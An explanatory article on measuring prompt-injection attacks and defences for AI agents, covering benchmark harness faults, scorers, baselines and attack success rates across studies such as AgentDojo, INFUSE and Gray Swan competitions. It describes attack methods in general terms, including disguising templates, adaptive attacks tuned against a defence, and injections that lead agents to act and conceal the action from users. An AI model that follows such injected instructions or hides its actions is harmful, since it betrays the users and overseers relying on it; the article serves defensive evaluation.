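The new harness also checks each scenario before running it. It rejects scenarios where the injection is in a file that the user's task never leads the agent to open, or where the attacker's goal needs a tool the agent doesn't have. It records blocked calls, so a reader can tell attacks that the defence stopped from those the agent never attempted.

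These checks can't guarantee that an injection reaches the agent, because the agent still has to open the file or email. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, read the injected content in 41 of the 43 attacks. It followed none of the injections, although the old harness had recorded an attack success rate of 62.8%. The fall to 0% doesn't show that the model is safe, or even that every earlier success was false. The new runs used 39 injections that the old harness had never planted, and Shaw suggests that a cruder attack might still work.

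Shaw also gave each model ten trivial tool-use tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten. Shaw calls its security unmeasurable because a model that can't use tools can't carry out an attack either. Gemma 4 12B passed all ten, although an earlier report had blamed its 100% false rejection rate on an inability to use tools.

The repaired measures still have weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Terra has a false rejection rate of 7.7% without any defence, which can only mean that it failed 4 of the 52 harmless tasks for other reasons. It failed 6 with a second model judging its tool calls, so the judge seems to have caused about two failures, though its listed false rejection rate is 11.5%. Shaw's utility measure also counts a task as done once the agent has used all the required tools, whatever arguments it gave them.

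This is one author's audit of one benchmark, so it can't show how common the defects are. AgentDojo's design makes the first two defects less likely, because it places injections where an agent solving the task correctly will encounter them and checks their effect on the environment. Shaw has released the new harness but is withholding the full attack suites and per-scenario results until final publication, so outsiders can't yet fully check the correction from 21.7% to 1.2%.

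### When the scorer changes the winner

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the choice of scorer can also reverse a ranking. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences scored how risky each response was. The language model Qwen3-30B judged whether each response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

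| Jailbreak | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under the keyword check and the classifier but last under Qwen3-30B, where persuasion ranked first. The researchers read the 50 translation responses that a separate scorer had selected for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker. Like Shaw's faulty scorer, the keyword check treated something that often accompanies a successful attack, in this case the absence of a refusal, as proof of one.

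The study doesn't show that Qwen3-30B's judgments are correct. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues haven't validated them against independent labels, and some of the jailbreaks used the same model to write or improve their prompts. When an attack produced several responses, the three procedures selected among them differently, so the gaps reflect both which responses were selected and how each scorer judged them.

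Agent benchmarks can often avoid this problem by using code to check whether an email was sent or a file changed. But the code can miss an attack that doesn't leave the expected trace. INFUSE uses both code and a language-model judge, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the two disagreed on about 11% of attacked runs. In roughly three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge marked the attack as successful. In the examples the researchers inspected, this was usually because the agent had started to follow the injection but hadn't produced the result the code checks for. When only the code marked the attack as successful, the agent had usually done something that the user's task called for anyway.

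The judge also makes errors. In a sample of runs that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had marked as complying with the injection. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the judge's error rate over the whole benchmark is probably lower. Reporting both scores at least shows how much the result depends on the scorer.

### Two firewalls on four benchmarks

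Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) became suspicious of existing benchmarks after their simple defence did extremely well on them. The defence consists of two firewalls, which are language models with fixed prompts and need no training. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from tool calls. The Sanitizer rewrites tool results to remove suspected injections before the agent reads them.

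They tested the firewalls on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. τ-bench simulates customer service conversations and has no attacks of its own, so the team added attempts to steal data. These are the results for GPT-4o with the Sanitizer alone:

| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, Sanitizer | Benign utility, without → with |
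|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.02% | 83.0% → 67.7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% → 59.1% |

Adding the Minimizer cut ASR on AgentDojo to exactly zero but reduced benign utility to 58.4%. On each benchmark, a firewall had the lowest ASR or tied for it. The comparison with other defences on AgentDojo is less reliable because the team couldn't reproduce the results for CaMeL and MELON and used the published figures instead.

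### Faults in the benchmarks

The faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo affect utility. Some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount due on a bill, so it can't complete the user's task even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the checker requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails.

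After the injections were moved and the checks were rewritten to look for the content the user had asked for, utility under attack for undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Some of this gain comes from a change in how utility is defined. Under AgentDojo's original definition, an agent fails the case if the attacker causes it to send an extra message. Under the revised check, it can still pass if it also sent the right summary. Both definitions are reasonable, but figures based on different definitions aren't comparable.

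The main fault in Agent Security Bench affects ASR. The benchmark splits each user task into two steps and has the agent choose tools for each. It then adds the attacker's tool to the selection even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose freely from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, ASR without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

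That is lower than GPT-4o's 16.3% with the Sanitizer on the original benchmark. Most of the protection a defence appears to provide on the original benchmark may therefore be against something the benchmark itself did to the agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attribute much of the remaining 16.3% to scoring, because some of the attacker's tools do nothing that looks harmful, so the Sanitizer doesn't remove them.

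Agent Security Bench measures utility by checking whether the agent called certain tools, in any order. Some models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, called every available tool at every step and got a perfect score. For future evaluations, Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using results from this benchmark or from InjecAgent, which doesn't measure utility. They recommend their revised version of AgentDojo instead.

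### A strong defence or a weak test?

An ASR of zero can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacks are weak. Comparing it with the undefended ASR helps to distinguish the two. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 57.7% of cases without a defence, so the Sanitizer clearly stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. On InjecAgent, the undefended ASR was only 8.3%, so there was little for any defence to prevent.

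Attacks that work on an undefended agent may still be easy for a defence to spot. To test this, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Sanitizer and PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack suite in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They began with one of AgentDojo's own attacks, then tried seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless information. In the last stage, a language model revised the injection up to ten times using feedback from the defence.

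| Defence | Broken by AgentDojo's attack | Added by templates | Added by adaptive attack | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The Sanitizer seems to be the stronger defence, but the difference is barely visible under AgentDojo's standard attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' project page lists ASRs on AgentDojo of 0.47% for PromptArmor, taken from earlier work, and zero for the Sanitizer. Under the staged attack, their ASRs differ by 45 percentage points.

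The templates alone broke the Sanitizer in 12.5% of cases, before the adaptive search began. A better set of static attacks would therefore have revealed part of the weakness with much less effort. The test covers only one suite and two defences. The team also doesn't report an undefended ASR for the three stages combined, so we can't tell from the 30% how much protection the Sanitizer still provides.

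### Which runs to leave out

Whether a tester excludes a faulty run should depend on what caused the outcome. If a harness error drops the injection, the case is invalid because the attack never took place. A case has to stay if the defence removed the injection, since the defence stopped the attack. The table applies the same reasoning to other outcomes.

| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
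| The harness failed to plant the injection or crashed before the agent could read it | Invalid: repair and rerun, or report as missing |
| The defence removed the injection or blocked the attacker's tool call | Failed attack |
| The agent never reached a correctly planted injection | Failed attack, with a note that the model never saw it |
| The agent recognised the injection and refused to follow it | Failed attack; score the user's task separately |
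| The agent stopped because it believed a false rule or error message in the injection | Successful attack if the attacker's goal was to stop the work |
| A time, step or cost limit ended the run after the attacker's goal was achieved | Successful attack |
| A limit ended the run earlier, and the deployed product has the same limit | Failed attack; score the user's task separately |
| A limit ended the run earlier, but only the test has that limit | Missing: rerun with a higher limit if possible |

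Agents can refuse for very different reasons. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish agents that recognised an injection from agents that lacked a permission, hit a real software error or believed a false rule that the attacker had planted. In an earlier snapshot of INFUSE's data, the judge found 100 refusals in 37,836 runs, and in 98 of them the agent also failed the user's task. Counting every refusal as a successful defence would hide broken runs and attacks meant to stop the agent from working.

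Budget limits can be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR of the 19 models tested on INFUSE, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence of robustness, because a cost cap cut its runs short. INFUSE caps spending at $1 to $3 per task, depending on the task. An expensive model reaches the cap in fewer steps, so it has less chance to complete either the user's goal or the attacker's.

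INFUSE's code-based scorer gives the same model an ASR of 11.4%. That figure may also be wrong, because code can misclassify ordinary actions as attacks and the scorer examined the same shortened runs. Only new runs with a higher cap could show how often Sonnet 4.6 would have followed the injections. INFUSE's data also include 972 attacked runs with no recorded call to a model. Unless the records are incomplete, those runs did not test whether the model would have resisted.

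### One set of results, three attack success rates

Excluding the wrong cases can make a useful defence look worthless. In this invented example, a tester runs 200 cases with and without a filter that removes injections from tool results. The harness fails to plant the injection in the same 20 cases in both runs.

| Outcome (invented) | No defence | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harness never planted the injection | 20 | 20 |
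| Filter removed the injection | 0 | 120 |
| Injection reached the model, attack failed | 108 | 36 |
| Injection reached the model, attack succeeded | 72 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The 24 successful attacks on the defended agent give three different ASRs, depending on the denominator:

| Cases in the denominator | ASR, no defence | ASR, filter |
|---|---|---|
| All planned cases | 72 ÷ 200 = 36.0% | 24 ÷ 200 = 12.0% |
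| Valid cases | 72 ÷ 180 = 40.0% | 24 ÷ 180 = 13.3% |
| Cases in which the injection reached the model | 72 ÷ 180 = 40.0% | 24 ÷ 60 = 40.0% |

The best headline figure is 13.3%. Dividing by all 200 planned cases counts the harness's errors as failed attacks, which makes both agents look safer than they are. If the tester can't rerun the 20 invalid cases, the defended agent's ASR over all 200 could be anywhere from 12% (if all 20 attacks would have failed) to 22% (if all 20 would have succeeded).

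Dividing by only the cases where the injection reached the model makes the filter seem useless, because it leaves out the 120 cases where the filter worked. The resulting 40% is still worth reporting separately, since it shows how often the model follows injections the filter misses.

A tester can calculate all three only if the harness saves each tool result twice, once as the tool returned it and once as the model received it. If the injection is missing from both copies, the defence didn't remove it, and the tester should look for a harness error. If it is missing only from the second copy, the log also has to show whether the defence removed it or the harness lost it.

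## Which baseline answers which question

After deciding which runs count, a tester needs a baseline to compare with the defended agent's ASR. Developers who sell a finished agent often use an API baseline. Researchers who study a single defence usually prefer a matched baseline, which uses the same model and harness with only the defence switched off.

One argument for the API baseline is that it matches the choice a buyer faces. A company that wants an assistant for its inbox can buy a defended agent or build a simple agent around a model API. Since it gets the whole product or none of it, it has little reason to care whether the protection comes from a filter, a careful prompt or a short list of tools. Some defences are also hard to switch off. CaMeL, for instance, replaces the usual agent loop with its own interpreter, so anyone who removes it has to choose another loop.

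Supporters of the matched baseline reply that a comparison with an API changes several things at once. If the product's harness offers fewer tools than the simple agent, or stops after fewer steps, some attacks will fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Buyers who already have their own harness also want to know what the defence alone would add, especially if it needs extra model calls or blocks harmless work.

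The API baseline shows whether a company would be safer with the product than with a simple agent. It doesn't show how much of any improvement comes from the defence, so claims about the defence's contribution need the matched baseline.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreaks and defences, treats every result as depending on five components: the model, the attack, the defence, the set of prompts and the judge. It considers two results directly comparable only if all the components and their relevant settings match. To measure a defence, it changes only that component and compares the results prompt by prompt. This can reveal attacks that succeed only when the defence is on, which the totals hide. If ASR falls from 12% to 4% over 100 cases (invented figures), the defence may have stopped eight attacks, or it may have stopped ten and let through two that the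 undefended agent had resisted. A few changes in either direction could be chance.

### Three arms

A developer can answer both questions by running the same cases in three conditions, or arms. The figures here are invented, and all three arms use the same model.

| Arm | Harness | Defence | ASR (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API | Simple published tool loop | None | 30% |
| Defence off | Developer's own | Off | 12% |
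| Defence on | Developer's own | On | 4% |

The plain API's ASR is 26 points higher than the finished product's. The harness accounts for 18 of those points (30 − 12) and the defence for 8 (12 − 4). It is fair to claim "Our agent has an ASR of 4%, against 30% for the same model in a simple loop", but not "Our defence cut ASR from 30% to 4%", because more than two thirds of that drop comes from the harness.

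The defence accounts for fewer percentage points than the harness but is slightly more effective in relative terms. The harness removes 60% of the successful attacks, and the defence removes 67% of those that remain. The defence might also remove more than 8 points in the plain loop, where there are more successful attacks to stop. Publishing all three ASRs lets readers calculate both the absolute and relative reductions.

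Each arm also needs its own benign utility measurement, since some of the 18 points could come from a harness that gets less done. With adaptive attacks, each arm needs a separate search with an equal budget.

An unprotected model API still needs a harness to run the benchmark, so two testers who both report "the API" as their baseline may have used different system prompts, tool descriptions and step limits. The simplest solution is to use a harness that others can run, such as the benchmark's default agent, and to publish any changes to it.

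### When the models differ too

If the product and the API baseline use different models, part of the gap comes from the models, and the three arms can't isolate that part. The tester can isolate it with a two-by-two design, running both models in the same harness with the defence off and on.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety and capability report published with the model in July 2026, includes comparisons of this kind. The coding test has 40 scenarios with 200 attack attempts each, and uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Its defence is a set of probes that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test has 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each. Its defence, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded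 with the models' extended thinking on.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 29.7% | 0% |

In the coding test, ASR is 7.03% for Opus 4.8 without probes and 0.18% for Opus 5 with them, a difference of 6.85 percentage points. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 6.47 points and the probes for 0.38. If the probes are added first, they account for 4.94 points and the model for 1.91. Neither order is more correct, so a single figure for the defence's share would be arbitrary. The probes' relative effect varies less, since they cut ASR by 70% on Opus 4.8 and 68% on Opus 5.

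That consistency doesn't extend to Mythos 5, where the probes barely changed the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. A developer who assumed that the benefit measured on Opus 5 also applied to Mythos 5 would be wrong.

In these results, a newer API without a defence sometimes beat an older model with one. In the coding test, Opus 5 without safeguards had a lower ASR than Opus 4.8 with probes. But in the browser test, Opus 4.8 with auto mode did far better than Opus 5 without it. The coding comparison needs some caution because Anthropic developed the attacks on an earlier set of models, which it doesn't name, and then transferred them. If that set included Opus 4.8, the test would exaggerate how much Opus 5 had improved.

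In a third test, where the agent operated a graphical interface, the probes had almost nothing to prevent on Opus 5. The model's failures all came from one of the 14 scenarios. Without extended thinking, ASR was 0.39% with no safeguards and 0.43% with probes, a difference of one successful attack in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as noise.

The browser test shows how the two questions differ. Anthropic ran both conditions in the harness of Claude Cowork, one of its products, so the difference in results shows what auto mode contributes. But Cowork always runs with at least the probes, so customers can't choose the version without safeguards. The useful baseline for a buyer would be Cowork with probes alone, but the browser results don't include it. They also don't include benign utility, so they don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless work.

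### What "unprotected API" means

An "unprotected" API baseline has no defence added by the tester, but the model itself may have been extensively trained against injections. The label can therefore hide large differences between models. In the browser test, for example, Opus 4.8's ASR without safeguards was more than eight times that of Opus 5.

A provider may also screen inputs or outputs on its own servers without telling the caller. When Anthropic compared Claude with other companies' models, it tested Claude without additional safeguards but had to use the other models' public endpoints, which it says "may or may not include additional safeguards".

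The effect of hidden safeguards depends on the comparison. If they operate in both arms of a matched test, the difference in ASR measures what the defence adds to them, which may be less than it would achieve alone. But if a developer runs an open-weight model on its own servers and compares it with a commercial API, only the API can have the provider's safeguards. Any such safeguards would make the developer's product look worse, even if its own defence worked well.

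A provider may also update a hosted model or its filters between two tests, and the caller cannot go back to the old version. Hong and colleagues therefore treat results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements", which describe a service on a particular date, not a permanent property of the model. They record the provider, model identifier, settings and time of each test. They can repeat a test exactly on models they run themselves, as long as the hardware, software and settings stay the same.

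An old baseline can mislead. For example, a developer might measure an API's ASR at 30% in March, then measure 15% in June for a defended agent built on the same API. If an update had already lowered the undefended ASR to 20% by June, the defence reduced successful attacks by a quarter, rather than the half suggested by the March baseline. Running the defended and undefended arms alternately, case by case, would expose both to nearly the same version of the service. A tester who can't do that could rerun part of the baseline at the end and check whether its ASR has changed.

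A more accurate label than "unprotected API" would include the model version, the date, the agent loop and a statement that the tester added no safeguards. It should also include any safeguards the provider documents.

### The competition behind Gray Swan's attacks

Anthropic's comparison with other providers uses attacks that people wrote in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the earlier competition it builds on. Gray Swan ran that competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

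Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 coding and 8 a graphical interface. Participants could see the conversation so far and the exact harmful action they had to cause, and they controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and concealed it from the user in its final answer. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't choose targets by reputation.

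Participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, but participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634. Dividing the successes by that number instead gives an overall ASR of 12.8%.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the risk in everyday use. Participants knew more about the agent than most real attackers would, and they could spend more effort on some models and scenarios than on others. Most models also ran with extended thinking off, so these figures may not hold for the same models with it on.

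The team then chose 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on every model. ASR rose to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse in the replay.

The mix of attacks helps explain such changes. The team took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so models that resisted well contributed fewer. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. These worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A set with more attacks from robust models would have been harder for every model, so the attack success rates depend partly on which models the attacks were taken from.

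### Anthropic's comparison with other providers

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used attacks from a newer round of the competition, which had 28 new scenarios. It kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts. All the models used extended thinking.

| Model | Added safeguards | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
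|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Unknown | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Unknown | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Unknown | 43.9% |

The gap between models depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With one attempt, the attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, a ratio of about 15. With 15 attempts, the ratio was 10.

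Hidden safeguards are unlikely to explain Claude's lead, because they would normally lower the other models' attack success rates. If GPT-5.6 Sol's endpoint has a filter, the model alone is probably more vulnerable to these attacks than the table shows. If Sol had come out ahead, it would have been unclear whether the model or a filter was responsible. The comparison doesn't show how well each company's finished agent would resist these attacks, since products such as Cowork add their own safeguards.

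Reusing successful attacks puts any model that helped to supply them at a disadvantage, and Anthropic says that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable for this reason. For a model released after the competition, such as Opus 5, these are transferred attacks. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is therefore the success rate of an attacker with 15 reused injections, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 might do better. In the coding test, where the attacker had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. The scenarios differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the coding figure is much higher.

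Developers may also have trained their models on similar attacks. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that they can train defences, but holds back some of the data for future tests. The new scenarios make it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but attack methods can carry over from one scenario to another. In the earlier competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Training against such a family does improve a model's defences, but a test with more attacks of the same type would overstate how well the model resists new types. Any company that received the data, including OpenAI and Meta, could have benefited from such training.

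### Another defence as the baseline

A buyer's third option may be to add a cheap defence to the plain API. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) makes this comparison for a defence that limits what an agent can do. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools. The plan names the tools the task needs and, where possible, the permitted arguments and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan.

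Shavit used logs that AgentDojo's developers had published instead of running a new agent. The logs cover the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with no defence and with four simple defences. Shavit used 21 of the 97 user tasks for development and kept the other 76 for testing, then recalculated all the published results on those 76. Without a defence, the ASR is 47.7% on all 97 tasks, 54.7% on the development tasks and 45.7% on the test tasks. Comparing the new defence's result on the 76 test tasks with the published 47.7% would have made the defence look slightly better than it was.

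| System on the 76 test tasks | How measured | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Agent run | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Delimiters around tool results | Agent run | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| User's request repeated | Agent run | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier | Agent run | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | Agent run | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Shavit: limits on tools | Replay | 9.6% | 60.1% |
| Shavit: limits on tools and arguments, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | Replay | 4.3% | 48.7% to 61.4% |
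| Shavit: limits on tools, arguments and order | Replay | 2.0% | 41.7% to 49.1% |

How impressive the 4.3% ASR looks depends on the baseline. It is less than a tenth of the undefended ASR, but only 2.2 points below the simpler tool filter's. The version that limits only the tools has a higher ASR than the filter, although Shavit notes that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The last three rows come from a different kind of test, a replay in which Shavit checked the calls in the undefended agent's logs and assumed that blocking a harmful call would have stopped the attack. A real agent might have found another way to carry out the attack, so the replay overstates security. It probably understates utility, because the agent might also have found another way to finish the user's task. In the lower utility figures, a task counts as failed if the defence flagged any call, and in the higher ones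 only if it blocked a call outright.

For these reasons, Shavit does not claim that the new defence beats the tool filter, even though two versions of the new defence have lower ASRs. The tests used the same tasks, model and attack, but different procedures. Settling the question would require running the agent with each defence in place.

Shavit tried to do this with GPT-5.2, a newer model, and began with 20 attacked runs on an undefended agent. The injection reached the agent every time, but none of the attacks succeeded. Shavit therefore didn't run the defended versions, and describes the 45.7% baseline as typical of older, more vulnerable agents. A company that uses GPT-5.2 would need stronger attacks to find out whether the tool filter or the new defence adds any protection.

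## What distorts a comparison between a defended agent and an API

A developer who compares a defended agent with a plain API can't tell how much of the gap comes from the harness unless they also test the agent with only its defence turned off. Tests from 2026 suggest that changing the harness can change the attack success rate (ASR) as much as adding a defence does.

### The same attacks in another harness

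Nguyen and colleagues ran the main INFUSE benchmark in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that lets the model run one shell command per turn. They then took 456 attacks that had succeeded there and replayed them in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, coding harnesses that give the model separate, structured tools. With the same model, task and attack, only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again. The counts of successful attacks in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

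| Harness | Model | Attacks replayed | Succeeded again | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 56.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 23 (18.9%) | 20.5% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 35 (35.7%) | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 25 (21.2%) | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 43 | 4 (9.3%) | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 8 (16.0%) | 56.0% |

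Every replayed attack had already succeeded once, and the screening formula shows that some attacks chosen this way will fail on a rerun even if nothing changes. The production harness therefore did not necessarily stop all of the 78% that failed.

Rerunning the same 456 attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent would separate the two effects. If a share r succeeded again, the new harnesses would preserve 22.4% ÷ r of the repeatable successes. With r at 56%, as in the earlier invented example, that would be 40%. The new harnesses would have no effect of their own only if r were as low as 22.4%.

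A test on a different task gives a rough idea of r. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had agents try to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel and repeated a run of 100 cases under identical settings. The total barely changed, from 56 successes to 52, but 11 of the first 56 failed the second time, which makes r about 80%. If INFUSE's attacks were equally repeatable, the new harnesses would preserve 28% of them, so most of the fall would come from the harness.

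Some of that fall may have little to do with security. GPT-4o-mini supplied more than half of the replayed attacks, and it completed only 20.5% of the user tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in the main benchmark. The replayed cases differ from those in the main benchmark, but the model seems to have performed poorly in the new harnesses in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem. It completed 56.0% of its replayed tasks, slightly more than its 52.6% in the main benchmark, yet only 7 of the 25 attacks worked again.

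The replay also can't show the overall ASR in Claude Code, because it leaves out attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent but might succeed in Claude Code. On the 20 attacks that the replayed cases came from, GPT-4o-mini's ASR in Mini-SWE-Agent was 46.5%. If 18.9% of those successes carried over to Claude Code, they would contribute about 9 percentage points to its ASR there. If 10% of the failures became successes (an invented figure), they would add about 5 more. To compare the two harnesses, a tester should therefore run a random sample of all cases in both.

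The choice between the two production harnesses mattered less. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 90 GPT-4o-mini attacks in both, and 22.2% succeeded in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI, a difference of four attacks that could easily be chance. They also checked whether how requests reached the model could explain the fall, but changing the route moved ASR by only 2.5 points.

### Harness effects in both directions

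A different harness doesn't always make an agent safer. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested coding agents on projects whose documentation led them to install software from an untrusted source. A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the attack before installing anything. On the same project, Claude Opus 4.8 caught one attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse on a variant that used an external web address instead of a local one, catching the attack in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI.

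Bagmar and Saraf credit the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but they swapped the whole harness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either feature. Each result also comes from repeated runs on a single project, so it is good evidence only about that attack.

The number of steps can change which harness looks safer. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in agents that operate computers, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in several harnesses. After the first round, ASR was slightly higher in Claude Code (33.5%) than in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant (29.9%). Overall ASR was 43.0% in Claude Code and 64.1% in OpenClaw. A plain API baseline that stops after one or two steps could miss a weakness that a longer run would reveal.

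In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an ASR of 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot raised ASR from 45.0% to 62.5% for injections in emails, but lowered it from 55.0% to 50.0% for injections in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job.

Part of the gap between harnesses may come from differences in which cases were run or how results were counted. The benchmark has 40 cases for each type of injection, and Wei and colleagues say they score each case by the majority outcome of three runs. But Nanobot's ASR for web injections is 33.3%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40. That rate would be possible with 24 cases, or if every run were counted separately.

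A model may succeed on different cases in two harnesses even when its totals are similar. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) measured task success without attacks on 570 cases, with three runs of each. Qwen's model succeeded in at least two of the three runs on 75 cases in Qwen Code but not in Inspect, and on 59 cases in Inspect but not in Qwen Code. The results therefore differed on 134 cases, although the totals differed by only 16. Some of those differences are probably due to chance. DeepSeek did 4.4 points better in its own harness than in Inspect, while GLM did 6.8 points worse in its own. A developer therefore can't correct an API comparison by subtracting a typical harness effect, because even the direction of the effect varies between models.

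### When the baseline is already near zero

Kodathala's 20-case Banking test of an authorisation gateway had a different problem, because no attack succeeded against either undefended model.

| Model | Condition | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No defence | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No defence | 0% | 100% | 60% |
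| | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway couldn't improve on an ASR of 0%, but it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered benign utility on both models. Kodathala acknowledges that this makes the gateway a net negative on this suite. With spotlighting, attacks succeeded in 2 of 20 cases on Gemini 3 Flash. That is too few to show that spotlighting generally makes the model less safe, but it shows that a defended agent can have an ASR above zero even when the undefended ASR is zero.

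No attack succeeded against Fable 5, but its completion rate for user tasks fell from 100% without attacks to 0% with them. It may have stopped working on a task when it detected an injection, or the injections may have made the tasks impossible to complete.

A percentage reduction makes no sense here. The relative reduction is:

(ASR without defence − ASR with defence) ÷ ASR without defence

The relative reduction is undefined when the undefended ASR is zero. If one attack in 20 succeeds without the defence, the relative reduction can only be 100%, 0% or negative. The absolute reduction, which is just the numerator, doesn't have this problem. The table shows how much a claim of "90% fewer attacks" can leave out.

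| ASR, no defence (invented) | ASR, defence | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Attacks stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 90% | 36 points | 360 |
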